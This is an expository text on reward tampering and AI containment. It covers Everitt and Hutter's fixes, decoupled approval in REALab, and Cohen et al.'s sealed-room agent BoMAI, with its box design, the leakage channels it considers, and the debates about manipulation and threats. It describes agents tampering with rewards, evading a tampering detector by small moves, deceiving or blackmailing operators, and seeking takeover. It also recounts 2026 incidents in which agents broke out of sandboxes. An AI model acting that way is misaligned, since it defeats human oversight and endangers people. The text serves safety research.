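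This design also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. The assumption fails if, say, other programs can read the agent's reward function and will trade only with agents whose goals they like, because changing the function would directly change the world. It is also easy to depart from this design by accident. Everitt and Hutter note that SARSA, a learning method that estimates the value of an action from what the agent actually does next, may naturally take future changes into account. Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will take the best next action, may naturally ignore them.

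*The Veto Variable* (2026) recounts that Everitt and Hutter reached a similar result in 2016 with Daniel Filan and Mayank Daswani. They found that an agent that can modify itself is safe if it judges the future by its present utility function, but dangerous if it uses whatever utility function it will have by then. An agent unaware of the issue may change its goals because it is indifferent to the change.

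### When people train the reward function

Reward functions are hard to write for most real tasks, so designers often train one on people's feedback while the agent works. The user can then correct reward gaming when it appears, but the agent can also gain reward by influencing the feedback. Everitt and Hutter give the hypothetical example of a robot that learns to bang its head against a wall because its user trains it by pressing a button on its head. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games because this makes the user's preferences easier to predict and satisfy.

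In the gridworld, feedback comes from an expert, who reports truthfully what the user wants, and a fool, who approves of everything. Suppose the agent already knows that the user wants the diamond, considers it equally likely that the user does or doesn't want the rocks, and has time to visit only one of the two people. If it takes all feedback at face value, it goes to the fool, because that visit guarantees 4 per step, while a visit to the expert leads to 4 or 1 with equal probability, an average of 2.5.

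Current-reward-function optimisation gives mixed results here. If the agent ignores future changes to its reward function, it has no reason to seek out either person. It learns from whichever one it happens to meet, so its designers must make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback. If the agent takes future changes into account and the two people chase it, it runs from both, because either might change its goal.

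Uninfluenceable reward learning removes the arrows from feedback to reward. The agent's reward depends directly on $\Theta_*$, the reward function the user really has in mind. The agent never sees $\Theta_*$, and uses feedback only as evidence about it. Under Bayes' rule, no policy $\pi$ can be expected to shift the agent's beliefs in a chosen direction:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(\Theta_* \mid \text{states and feedback}) \mid \pi\right] = P(\Theta_*).$$

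The fool would approve of rocks whether or not the user wanted them, so a visit to the fool teaches the agent nothing. The three rocks are still worth 0 on average, and the agent expects 1 per step. A visit to the expert is still worth 2.5, because the agent can leave the rocks out if the user doesn't want them. The agent therefore goes to the expert.

The remaining incentive is to make feedback more informative, which Everitt and Hutter consider typically desirable. But the designer must specify how likely each piece of feedback is, given what the user wants and what the agent has done. The agent can't learn this from data, because it never observes $\Theta_*$. If the designer wrongly specifies that the fool is as reliable as the expert, the agent will visit whichever is nearer and may fill the goal area with unwanted rocks.

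Counterfactual reward learning uses a safe policy that the designer picks in advance, such as walking straight to the expert. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and what it would learn about the user on the way. It then works out what feedback it would have received under the safe policy, and scores the plan with the reward function that this feedback would have produced. The agent's real actions have no causal path to the imagined feedback, so it gains nothing by flattering the fool. It still has reason to find out what the expert would have told it.

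This method needs a causal model good enough to answer such questions, and a safe policy that would produce useful feedback. If the safe policy is to stand still, there is no feedback, both $\Theta$ values are 0, and all plans look equally worthless. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) treats counterfactual reward learning and several other fixes as special cases of a single objective.

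### Rewarding beliefs instead of pictures

An agent that earns reward for what its camera shows can cover the lens with a picture of a full goal area. To remove the incentive, designers can base the reward on the agent's belief about the board, meaning the probability it gives to each possible state. The agent updates this belief using its previous belief, its last action and the new observation. If it has just covered its lens, its belief can account for this, so a picture of four diamonds need not persuade it that four diamonds are there.

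The change deletes the arrow from observation to reward, but a path remains through the agent's beliefs, so the graph alone doesn't show that the design is safe. Showing that also requires the averaging argument used for uninfluenceable learning. Suppose the reward for a belief is the average reward of the states it covers, weighted by their probabilities, and the agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule using the model it plans with. Then the reward it expects depends on the states it expects to bring about, and it can't raise that reward by distorting its observations. Its only reason to influence them is to get better information.

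The reward function must be able to read the agent's beliefs, and the beliefs must be accurate. If the agent's model doesn't account for pictures blocking the lens, a picture that gets there by accident will mislead it. The agent could also gain by damaging the model that produces its beliefs, so that it later believes in diamonds that aren't there. Everitt and Hutter prevent this by having the agent evaluate all plans with its current predictive model, just as it does with its current reward function. An agent that ignores future changes to its model has no reason to cause or prevent such damage.

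### Grading an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed decoupled approval, a change to the training procedure, in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, $a$, and asks a supervisor about the other, $k$. The supervisor's approval, $\delta(s,k)$, reflects how good $k$ would be in the long run, so the agent only has to maximise approval one step at a time. Training then makes $k$ more or less likely according to the score the agent receives.

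Suppose the agent can either work, which has an approval of 1, or press a button, which has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score. If the supervisor grades the action the agent carries out, working scores 1 and pressing scores 10, so the agent learns to press. Under decoupled approval, the supervisor grades an action the agent asks about, which is chosen independently of the one it carries out. If the agent presses half the time, this adds an average of 5 to the score for either action. Working then scores 6 on average and pressing scores 5, so training favours work.

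The general proof takes two lines. Let $c$ be the amount that tampering adds to the score, and let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy. The expected training update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k\mid s)\right].$$

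The last term splits into a product because the agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently and $c$ depends only on what $a$ does. The product's final factor is 0 because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. The expected update is therefore the same as it would be without tampering, even though the arrow from the agent's action to the score is still there.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a 3D simulation in which an agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. The agent's task was to collect apples, including a large one behind a locked door. An episode counted as tampering if the score the agent read ever differed from the true score by more than 10.

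| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with penalties from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks during training, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval matched that rate. Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from maximising approval one step at a time. Agents trained this way didn't go looking for the blocks, but tampered when they came across them on the way to apples. The detector caught all tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to shift the two blocks a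 little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

In a version based on Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%, but only to 19% without a correction for how often the agent asks about each action. The feedback was the same with and without the correction, so an analyst can't always tell from feedback alone what an agent will learn to pursue.

The approval in these tests came from a neural network trained on the true rewards. A human supervisor would have to judge actions that nobody had taken, and would make more mistakes. The proof also assumes that tampering raises the scores of all actions equally. This fails for what Uesato and colleagues call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise only their own scores. For example, the agent might send the supervisor a message praising such messages. If the supervisor then approved more of the messages but no more of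 honest work, training would favour sending them.

### The outside world as a means

These changes remove particular routes near the reward, but the agent can still affect the outside world, and any of the routes can pass through it. The agent can change the reward function by persuading a technician to edit it, influence the feedback by bribing the user, and alter the camera's input by hiring someone to cover the lens. If a fix has removed the last part of a route, going through the outside world doesn't restore that route. But an agent that wants to preserve its reward function still has reason to keep programmers away from that function, and an agent that wants better information about the user has reason to get it from anyone who might know.

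The agent can also still increase its reward by changing the task state, and this too can involve affecting the outside world. Even if its reward function is unaltered and its feedback and observations are accurate, an agent rewarded for diamonds has the same reasons as Omohundro's chess-playing robot to acquire resources and avoid being switched off.

The incentive is even stronger for an ordinary reinforcement learner that can tamper. In their paper on BoMAI, Cohen and colleagues write that the best plan for such an agent, if it is capable enough, is to take over the world, neutralise everyone who could interfere, and give itself maximal reward for the rest of its lifetime. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the 2022 paper by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, adds that under two assumptions a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would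 outcompete people for resources such as energy. To keep an agent from using the outside world to gain reward, a designer has to stop its actions from reaching that world, or stop their effects from returning in time to influence any reward the agent is trying to maximise.

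## A sealed room and short episodes

BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, shares a sealed room with one person and tries to maximise only the reward of the current episode. The episode ends before that person can leave. Cohen and colleagues chose this arrangement so that the agent gains nothing by affecting the outside world. Its rewards for the episode are final before its actions can have any effect there.

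### Inside the room

At each step, BoMAI prints a text of limited length on a screen. The person in the room, called the operator, reads it and types a reply, also of limited length, along with a reward between 0 and 1. The reply is the agent's observation. Each episode has a fixed number of steps, $m$, and in episode $i$ BoMAI tries to maximise the expected value of

$$\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)},$$

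where $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$ of that episode. Rewards from earlier and later episodes do not appear in the sum.

The room has one door, and no information can leave while it is closed. The operator can press a button to end the episode and open the door. Before the door opens, the computer fills in every remaining step with a reward of 0 and an empty observation. If an episode has ten steps and the operator presses the button after the sixth, steps seven to ten score 0 and the total is final before the operator walks out. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again. Every episode has a time limit. The computer has no connection to the outside and runs a formally verified operating system, whose designers have proved mathematically that the code meets its specification.

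The automatic zeros keep an episode's total from depending on anything that happens after the door opens. Any fixed number would do this, but the choice affects how BoMAI treats the operator. If the remaining steps scored 1, the agent could get the maximum total by driving the operator out at once. Because they score 0, it has a reason to keep the operator in the room.

Cohen and colleagues include a human operator to give the rewards because nobody knows how to write a program that recognises a good argument or a promising research agenda. For a simple task, a program could give the rewards and the agent would be just as isolated, so the operator is not there as a safety measure.

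### The diagram, arrow by arrow

Cohen and colleagues draw the setup as a causal influence diagram. The state of the room covers everything in it, including the operator's opinions and mood. In simplified form, the arrows are these:

- action → room state, because the operator reads the text
- room state → observation, and room state → reward, because the operator types both
- room state → next room state, because the operator remembers what has happened
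- earlier observations and rewards → action, which are information links
- outside world → later outside world
- room state at the end of episode $i$ → outside world, because the operator leaves
- outside world → room state at the start of episode $i+1$, because an operator comes in

Only the last two arrows connect the room with the outside world, and both represent influence that occurs between episodes. The only utility nodes are the rewards of episode $i$.

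We can apply the path test for an instrumental control incentive (ICI) by treating the agent's policy for the whole episode as a single decision. The agent can have an ICI on the outside world only if a directed path runs from that decision, through the outside world, to a reward in episode $i$. The first half of the path exists, since the text on the screen can change the operator's mind and so affect what the operator does after leaving the room. The second half is missing because, once episode $i$ is over, arrows from the outside world lead only to its own later states and to the rooms of later episodes, whose rewards are not utility nodes for episode $i$. BoMAI therefore has no ICI on the outside world, whatever the probabilities are.

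The state of the outside world before episode $i$ affects that episode's rewards, because it determines who comes in and how generous they are. BoMAI would value control over this, but no action in episode $i$ can change what happened before it began. In episode $i-1$, the agent could have asked the operator to send in a more generous colleague next time. But it was then maximising the rewards of episode $i-1$, and the colleague would have arrived too late to raise them.

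Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis, since BoMAI has reason to seek power only inside the room. They expect a sufficiently advanced agent to infer that an outside world exists, even though it never observes it directly, and they don't rely on keeping it ignorant. The agent must also learn that influencing that world brings no reward, and whether it does depends on its experience and its prior over world models.

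### Why isolation and short episodes need each other

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an episode has ten steps and honest work earns 0.7 per step, or 7 in total. BoMAI could instead spend part of the episode persuading the operator to send in a friend who will type 1 whatever appears on the screen. That would lower this episode's total to 5 but raise the next one's to 10. BoMAI counts only the current episode, so it does the honest work. An agent that also counted the next episode would choose persuasion, which earns 15 over the two episodes, compared with 14 for honest work. The room is equally well sealed in both cases, but the agent can still influence the next episode through the operator, who leaves the room and sends in the friend.

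Sealing a computer is even less effective if the person who reads its screen is free to act on what it prints. Cohen (2019) presented an early version of BoMAI in a forum post, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. He remarks there that the AI in the "AI box" experiments is not really boxed, because its text goes straight to someone in the outside world. BoMAI's operator is inside the box and can act on the text only after the rewards are final.

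Now suppose the agent counts only the current episode, but the room isn't fully sealed, so a message can reach someone outside who can alter the rewards the computer records. Arranging this takes two steps, which earn nothing, and each of the other eight steps then earns 1. The plan earns 8 in total, while honest work earns 7. The diagram now has a path from the agent's action, through the outside world, to a reward in the same episode.

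If the episode were shortened to six steps, the plan would earn 4 and honest work would earn 4.2, so the agent would do the honest work. But the path would still exist, and a quicker accomplice would make the plan worthwhile again. Short episodes remove the path only if they end before any influence can return.

A path through the outside world needs an arrow out of the room and an arrow back in, so blocking either one during the episode would remove the incentive. For example, designers could let text out but nothing in, and BoMAI would still gain nothing from the text's effects outside. Cohen and colleagues focus on blocking the arrow out, which also prevents the agent from having unplanned effects on the outside world before the operator leaves.

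### Building the box

Cohen and colleagues describe a design for the room that they consider elaborate but within the budget of a nation or a large company. The operator sits in a glass box surrounded by a near-vacuum, then a concrete box, a second near-vacuum and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic waves. Each layer has an airtight door. The computer is in the inner wall of the inner concrete box, so the operator can see the screen through the glass but can't reach the hardware.

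The operator types without a keyboard, by blocking laser beams that cross the glass box. Blocking one particular beam ends the episode and opens the doors. If the pressure rises in either vacuum during an episode, sensors trigger a mechanism that erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the operator's job would be much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

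The argument that no useful signal can get out rests on three assumptions about physics:

1. Information can cross space only through matter waves such as sound, packets of matter, light or gravitational waves.
2. The operator cannot start a nuclear reaction using only body and clothes.
3. The operator cannot control the emission of any massive particles that pass through glass.

The second assumption limits the energy available for sending a signal. The hardest channel to block is vibration through the solid support that holds up the glass box, and only a box in orbit could do without a support. Very low frequencies carry too little information in the time available, and the operator lacks the energy to produce very high ones, so the designers only have to block a finite band. One section of the support would damp vibrations in that band, for example by generating opposite ones, and another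 would add enough random noise to mask what remained. Cohen and colleagues leave open how to build the damping section.

They also consider less likely channels, such as neutrinos. A human body blocks neutrinos slightly better than air does, so an extremely sensitive detector outside could in theory track the operator's movements. But a typical person blocks only about one neutrino every few years.

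Even if all this worked, the box would only limit how many bits the operator could send out in an episode. The diagram has no arrow from the room to the outside world while the door is closed, so it requires that the operator send none. Even a channel that carries a few bits would need an arrow, and a CID cannot show how little information an arrow carries. A few bits might be harmless, or they might be a signal that somebody outside is waiting for.

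In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, one reader objected to the first assumption because people can only show that something is impossible under their current model of physics, and a superintelligent agent might have a better model. Cohen replied that designers can still estimate the probability that a person or computer with limited energy could send information in some other way, and thought this quite unlikely. Cohen added that if scientists discovered such a channel, the operators could shut BoMAI down or modify the box. That wouldn't help if BoMAI discovered the channel first.

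### Isolation that failed

Developers normally isolate AI models with software, and in 2026 several such arrangements failed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. A CID based on the tests' specification would have had no arrow from the models to those systems. Telling the models that they were isolated may also have made them less careful.

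In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes, or closed software environments, had used an unsanctioned channel. Some 700 agents took part in the attack. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that, as METR reconstructed it, they mainly wanted to understand how the test's scoring program worked.

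This was a possible route to reward through the outside world. The agents' actions affected outside computers, and what they learned there could shape later actions that could raise their scores. Under Everitt and Hutter's distinction, this would be an incentive for information, not control, because the route passes through the agents' own later actions. It still gave the agents a reason to break into another company's systems. BoMAI's room would block such a route too, since no information from outside could reach the agent before the episode ended.

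### What the agent can gain from the operator

BoMAI can still influence the operator during the episode. The operator gives the rewards, so a path runs from the agent's text, through the operator's state of mind, to the reward. BoMAI therefore has an ICI on the operator. Designers cannot remove this path, because good work also earns its reward through it. As Cohen and colleagues acknowledge, the agent has an incentive to give convincing answers, which will be correct only to the extent that the operator can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

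Two of the readers who won small cash prizes for their comments on Cohen's post pressed this point. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote that the system would produce "answers that look good to a human" instead of good answers, and that anyone who relied on it would soon fall behind people with less restricted AI advisers. Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI alignment, asked whether BoMAI would manipulate the operator's mind to get maximum reward if it could. Cohen agreed that it would. Dai also objected that "benign", Cohen's word for the agent at the time, was too strong. The paper's title now calls the agent "unambitious".

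It is uncertain how often manipulation would be the best strategy. Dai put the probability above 0.9 if the conversation and the individual answers were long enough, and suggested limiting the length of both. Cohen expected manipulation to be harder than other tasks.

Dai also raised a question that BoMAI has reason to answer falsely. Suppose the operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment, and the true answer is yes. In a ten-step episode, an honest answer might earn a reward of 1 at the first step, after which the operator leaves and the other nine steps score 0. A convincing "no" might earn 0.7 and keep the operator in the room for nine more steps at 0.7 each, for a total of 7 instead of 1.

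As a partial fix, Dai proposed that the operator enter one reward for the whole episode, at any time. Cohen agreed that this would work and that entering the reward could end the episode. The operator could then reward the honest answer and leave without reducing BoMAI's reward, so BoMAI would no longer gain by prolonging the conversation. It would still do better by answering "no" if the operator preferred to hear that. Cohen also narrowed the original claim that BoMAI would do whatever task people wanted, limiting it to tasks that an operator can score without leaving the room. Giving an answer that sounds plausible is such a task, but giving the true answer may not be.

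Cohen's broader reply was that a deceived operator is not a catastrophe, so people can adjust the setup and try again. For example, they could divide the room and have a second operator, whose only power is to end the episode, watch the first for signs of manipulation.

Dai thought that repeated attempts would add to the risk. Some kinds of manipulation might do great harm once the operator left, for instance by making the operator spread a dangerous and very persuasive idea. If one kind in ten were that dangerous, and each new version of the setup led BoMAI to a different kind at random, the chance of meeting a dangerous one within five versions would be 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. Cohen doubted that the risk was large, because BoMAI would select for reward in the room and have no incentive to favour kinds that did damage outside.

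Another reader argued that BoMAI is safe because its operator is easy to manipulate, so the agent would never attempt anything harder, including escape. On this view, the design is useless for any problem harder than manipulating a person, and making the operator more resistant would increase the agent's incentive to break out. Cohen disagreed, writing that BoMAI is safe because it has no goals in the outside world, which is true "if and only if the box is secure". If the box were not secure, Cohen would accept the reader's conclusion. They therefore disagree mainly about whether anyone can build a secure box.

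### Better informed operators

Cohen and colleagues suggest using repeated episodes to get from convincing answers to correct ones:

1. BoMAI proposes a solution, and the operator finds it convincing.
2. People test the solution outside and discover that it is faulty, which teaches them more about the problem.
3. A team of these better informed people goes in and asks for a new proposal.
4. One episode later, they have BoMAI argue as strongly as it can against that proposal.
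5. If the argument convinces them, they have learned still more, and they ask for another proposal.

Short episodes help here because BoMAI has already received its reward for the earlier proposal and gains nothing by defending it. An agent that cared about its long-term record might defend the proposal, but BoMAI has an incentive to criticize it as convincingly as it can.

Dai replied that the criticism, too, might only sound convincing. The team would need a criticism of the criticism, then a reply to that, and so on. If every claim invited three serious objections, a search five levels deep would end in 3⁵ = 243 lines of argument. Cohen conceded that the search grows exponentially, but expected the operators to become better at rejecting bad reasoning than good reasoning. Correct reasoning would then become a good way for BoMAI to sound convincing.

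A debate could take over some of the search. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) adapts a proposal by Irving, Christiano and Amodei in which two AI agents argue over a yes-or-no question and a person decides. One agent earns reward for "yes" and the other for "no". The hope is that few false arguments will remain convincing when an intelligent opponent is looking for flaws. Outside the sealed room, either agent could gain by seizing power to settle the debate in its own favour. The paper therefore proposes putting both agents in the room with the operator and making both lose if the door opens early.

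Dai had already found a problem with debates when discussing the 2019 post. A losing agent could claim that its opponent was manipulating the operator and tell the operator to stop reading the opponent's messages. Cohen suggested that the operator obey, then give the accuser a 25% chance of winning. But an agent that really was manipulating the operator would then win 75% of the time even when its opponent exposed it. Cohen then relied on the assumption that manipulating a judge is harder than exposing the manipulation. Dai could not find an argument for this in the original debate proposal, and Cohen had little to add.

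### Threats

Cohen and colleagues consider blackmail a more serious problem than deception. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless the operator gave it high rewards. Such a threat would normally be hard to believe, since carrying it out would bring the agent no further reward. But if the agent had already started a process that would cause the damage, it would have no reason to stop it, because it is indifferent to the outside world.

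They give two reasons for thinking that this is not extremely dangerous. First, BoMAI can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving, knowingly or not. An operator who received a threat could defeat it by doing nothing outside as a result of the episode, so the threat would not be credible. Second, they doubt that a threat to destroy humanity would be the most credible one available to the agent.

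The first reason depends on the operator recognising the threat and keeping to a strict rule. The operator might have to throw away a useful design from the same episode, because the agent could use the design to cause the threatened damage. An operator who was already frightened or under the agent's influence might act on the threat anyway. Colleagues could enforce the rule by discarding everything from an episode that contained a threat, but only if the operator told them about it.

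### Work that suits a sealed room

BoMAI receives all of an episode's reward before the door opens, so consequences that appear later can't change that reward. One commenter gave the example of advice to build wind farms. The advice may look good in the room, but the farms might later kill so many birds that insect pests spread. By then the episode is over and its reward can't be lowered. The operators can learn from the mistake, and the agent may hear about it in a later episode, but it will still choose advice by how good it looks at the time.

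Cohen suggested sending in an eminent cancer researcher to ask for a research proposal. The researcher could test the proposal outside and return with a better understanding even if it failed. BoMAI could also do work that a machine can check. For example, an automated laboratory could read its text as a sequence of amino acids, make the protein, measure some property of it and give a reward based on the result. The laboratory would have to be inside the box, which Cohen noted would make it even more important that nothing could leak out.

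The 2021 paper also describes a version of BoMAI that people could reward for improving their understanding. After the conversation, the operator reads a description of a possible event and states a probability, $c$, that it will happen. The agent's score is $\log c$ if the event happens and $\log(1-c)$ if it doesn't. Suppose BoMAI assigns the event a probability of 0.9. Using natural logarithms, its expected score is −0.69 if the operator says 0.5, −0.33 if the operator says 0.9 and −0.47 if the operator says 0.99. BoMAI therefore does best by leading the operator to state the same probability it assigns, and exaggerating lowers its expected score.

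People find out later whether the events happened and record the results in a log that BoMAI can read. The agent predicts how the log will continue as though its actions could not affect it, so it has no incentive to make events turn out as it predicted. Cohen had considered a similar agent before designing BoMAI, and pointed out in the 2019 post that it might not answer the question it was asked. If someone asked how to cure cancer, it might teach them economics instead, because that would improve their predictions more. Basing the predictions on the question could reduce this problem. The agent would still need the sealed room, because with outside access it could gain power and replace the operator with a better forecaster.

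## How the boxed agent learns what its actions do

The diagram of BoMAI's room has no route from the agent's text, through the outside world, to the current episode's reward. But BoMAI plans with a world model it has learned from experience, not with the diagram, and if that model wrongly contains such a route, the agent will try to use it. Cohen and colleagues therefore warn that good properties in a causal influence diagram don't by themselves show that an agent in that situation will behave well. The route must also be missing from the agent's world model, but BoMAI begins without knowing that there is a room, an operator or a door.

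### From experience to a plan

Each of BoMAI's world models, written $\nu$, uses the whole history and the agent's next action to assign a probability to each possible observation and reward. It need not contain anything a person would recognise as a room or an operator. It can also carry information from one episode to the next, so it can model an operator who remembers conversations from earlier episodes.

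BoMAI considers a countable class of such models, $\mathcal{M}$, which means that they could all appear on one numbered list, even if the list never ends. Each model starts with a prior weight $w(\nu)$ above 0, and the weights add up to 1. At the start of episode $i$, BoMAI does the following:

1. Update the weight of every model by Bayes' rule, using the history $h_{<i}$ of all earlier episodes.
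2. Pick the model with the highest weight, $\hat\nu^{(i)}$.
3. Find the policy with the highest expected total reward for episode $i$, on the assumption that $\hat\nu^{(i)}$ is true.
4. Follow that policy until the episode ends.

The update in the first step is

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<i}) = \frac{w(\nu)\,P_\nu(h_{<i})}{\sum_{\rho \in \mathcal{M}} w(\rho)\,P_\rho(h_{<i})},$$

where $P_\nu(h_{<i})$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the observations and rewards in the history, given the actions that came before them. A model gains weight when it gave what happened a higher probability than its rivals did.

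As an invented example, suppose each episode has one step, the reward is 0 or 1, and BoMAI has two models of what the operator likes.

| | Chance of reward for a short answer | Chance of reward for a long answer | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Model B has the higher weight at first, so BoMAI prints a long answer. The operator gives it 0. This outcome had a probability of 0.7 under model A and 0.4 under model B. Multiplying each model's weight by its probability gives 0.40 × 0.7 = 0.28 for A and 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.24 for B. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.52, gives the new weights. Model A now has the higher weight, so BoMAI prints a short answer in the next episode.

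BoMAI could instead have averaged the predictions of all its models. In the comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen pointed out that using only one prevents several dangerous models with small weights from combining to influence a plan. But if a dangerous model has the largest weight, the plan depends entirely on that model.

### Handing an episode to a mentor

If model B had been ahead by more, and long answers had sometimes earned a reward, BoMAI might have kept printing long answers and never learned that short ones did better. To learn about actions it wouldn't choose, BoMAI sometimes hands a whole episode to a human mentor, who picks every action. The mentor is a different person from the operator. In the 2019 version of the design, Cohen and colleagues put the mentor in a sealed room too, with no way out until the operator leaves.

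BoMAI keeps a second set of weights, over a class $\mathcal{P}$ of policies that the mentor might be following, and updates it only when the mentor acts. Before each episode it works out how much it would expect to learn, about both the world and the mentor, if the mentor took over. This expected information gain is

$$\mathrm{IG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{\nu,\pi} w_{\text{after}}(\nu,\pi)\,\log\frac{w_{\text{after}}(\nu,\pi)}{w_{\text{before}}(\nu,\pi)}\right],$$

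where $w(\nu,\pi)$ is the weight of a world model multiplied by the weight of a mentor policy, and the expectation averages over everything BoMAI thinks could happen in the episode. The sum is 0 if the episode leaves all the weights unchanged, and it grows as they move further. The mentor then takes the episode with probability

$$p_i = \min(1,\ \eta \times \mathrm{IG}),$$

where $\eta$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses.

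Suppose in this example that BoMAI already knows the mentor would print a short answer. A reward of 1 would raise model A's weight from 0.54 to 0.70, and a reward of 0 would lower it to 0.28. With natural logarithms, the expected information gain is about 0.086, so with $\eta$ = 2 the mentor takes the next episode with probability 0.17. Once model A's weight reaches 0.99, that probability is below 0.01.

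Many reinforcement learners explore by trying actions at random, but this can fail when a mistake changes the world permanently. An agent that chose its own experiments to learn as much as possible would be worse. In a reply on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen wrote that such an agent would have to try killing everyone to check that this wasn't a cheat code. BoMAI explores only what its human mentor is willing to try, and the probability formula determines when it explores.

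### Four theorems

Cohen and colleagues prove four results about how well this procedure learns. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $\pi^h$ the mentor's policy, $\pi^*$ the policy BoMAI follows when it plans for itself, and $\pi^B$ its overall policy, which mixes $\pi^h$ and $\pi^*$. $P_\mu^{\pi}$ gives the probability of events when $\pi$ picks the actions and $\mu$ produces the observations and rewards.

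The first theorem limits how often BoMAI calls on the mentor:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu^{\pi^B}\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty} p_i^2\right] < \infty.$$

The proof relies on a limit to how much BoMAI can learn. The mentor takes episode $i$ with probability $p_i$, so BoMAI expects to learn at least $p_i \times \mathrm{IG}$ from it. Since $p_i$ is at most $\eta \times \mathrm{IG}$, that amount is at least $p_i^2/\eta$. Over its lifetime, BoMAI can't learn more than its initial uncertainty, which is the entropy of its prior, and the designers choose a prior with finite entropy. The sum of $p_i^2$ over all episodes is therefore finite, so $p_i$ falls to 0 with probability 1.

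This doesn't mean the mentor can ever stop for good. If $p_i$ were 1/$i$, for example, the squares would add up to about 1.64, but the expected number of episodes the mentor handles would keep growing without limit. It would grow slowly, reaching only about 14 in the first million episodes. Cohen and colleagues suggest that people could dismiss the mentor once they were satisfied with BoMAI's performance, though further improvement would then no longer be guaranteed.

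According to the second theorem, BoMAI's predictions of what would happen if the mentor took over become accurate:

$$\lim_{i\to\infty}\ \max_{\bar h}\ \left|P_\mu^{\pi^h}(\bar h \mid h_{<i}) - P_{\hat\nu^{(i)}}^{\pi^h}(\bar h \mid h_{<i})\right| = 0 \quad \text{with probability 1,}$$

where $\bar h$ ranges over everything that could happen in episode $i$. Suppose the chosen model went on misjudging the probability of some outcome by at least $\varepsilon$. The true model always keeps some weight, so BoMAI would see a real chance of that outcome occurring and changing its weights. It would then expect to learn something from the mentor, which would keep $p_i$ from falling to 0 and contradict the first theorem.

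The proof includes a minimum for $p_i$, which gives some idea of how slow this could be. If $z$ is the lowest weight that the true model and the true mentor policy ever have together, then an error of $\varepsilon$ makes $p_i$ at least

$$\min\left\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\, z^3 \varepsilon\left(1-\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}\right)^2\right\}.$$

With $\eta$ = 1, $z$ = 0.1 and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1, this comes to about one in eight million. The real probability may be far higher, but the theorem guarantees only this minimum. BoMAI can't calculate the minimum because it doesn't know which model is true.

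The third theorem is the same statement with $\pi^*$ in place of $\pi^h$, so BoMAI also comes to predict correctly what follows from its own choices (on-policy accuracy). The proof relies mainly on an earlier result of Hutter's, which shows that predictions made with the most probable model so far approach the true probabilities, provided that the true model had some weight at the start. This result applies to BoMAI's overall behaviour, which is a mixture of the mentor's policy and its own. Once the mentor takes fewer than half the episodes, any error about $\pi^*$ is at most twice the error about the mixture, so it disappears as well.

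The last theorem concerns reward. Let $V_\mu^\pi(h_{<i})$ be the expected reward in episode $i$ if $\pi$ picks the actions. Then

$$\liminf_{i\to\infty}\ \left[V_\mu^{\pi^B}(h_{<i}) - V_\mu^{\pi^h}(h_{<i})\right] \ge 0 \quad \text{with probability 1.}$$

In the long run, BoMAI does at least as well as the mentor would. Suppose its predictions for both policies are within 0.1 of the truth, and it chooses its own plan because it predicts a total of 7.0 for that plan and 6.8 for the mentor's. The true value of its own plan is then at least 6.9, and the true value of the mentor's is at most 6.9. If the two predictions were closer together, BoMAI's plan could turn out slightly worse than the mentor's, but this possible shortfall shrinks as the prediction errors shrink.

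The theorem's comparison always starts from the history BoMAI has actually produced. If BoMAI's earlier answers have made every operator suspicious and stingy, the mentor it is compared with faces those same operators.

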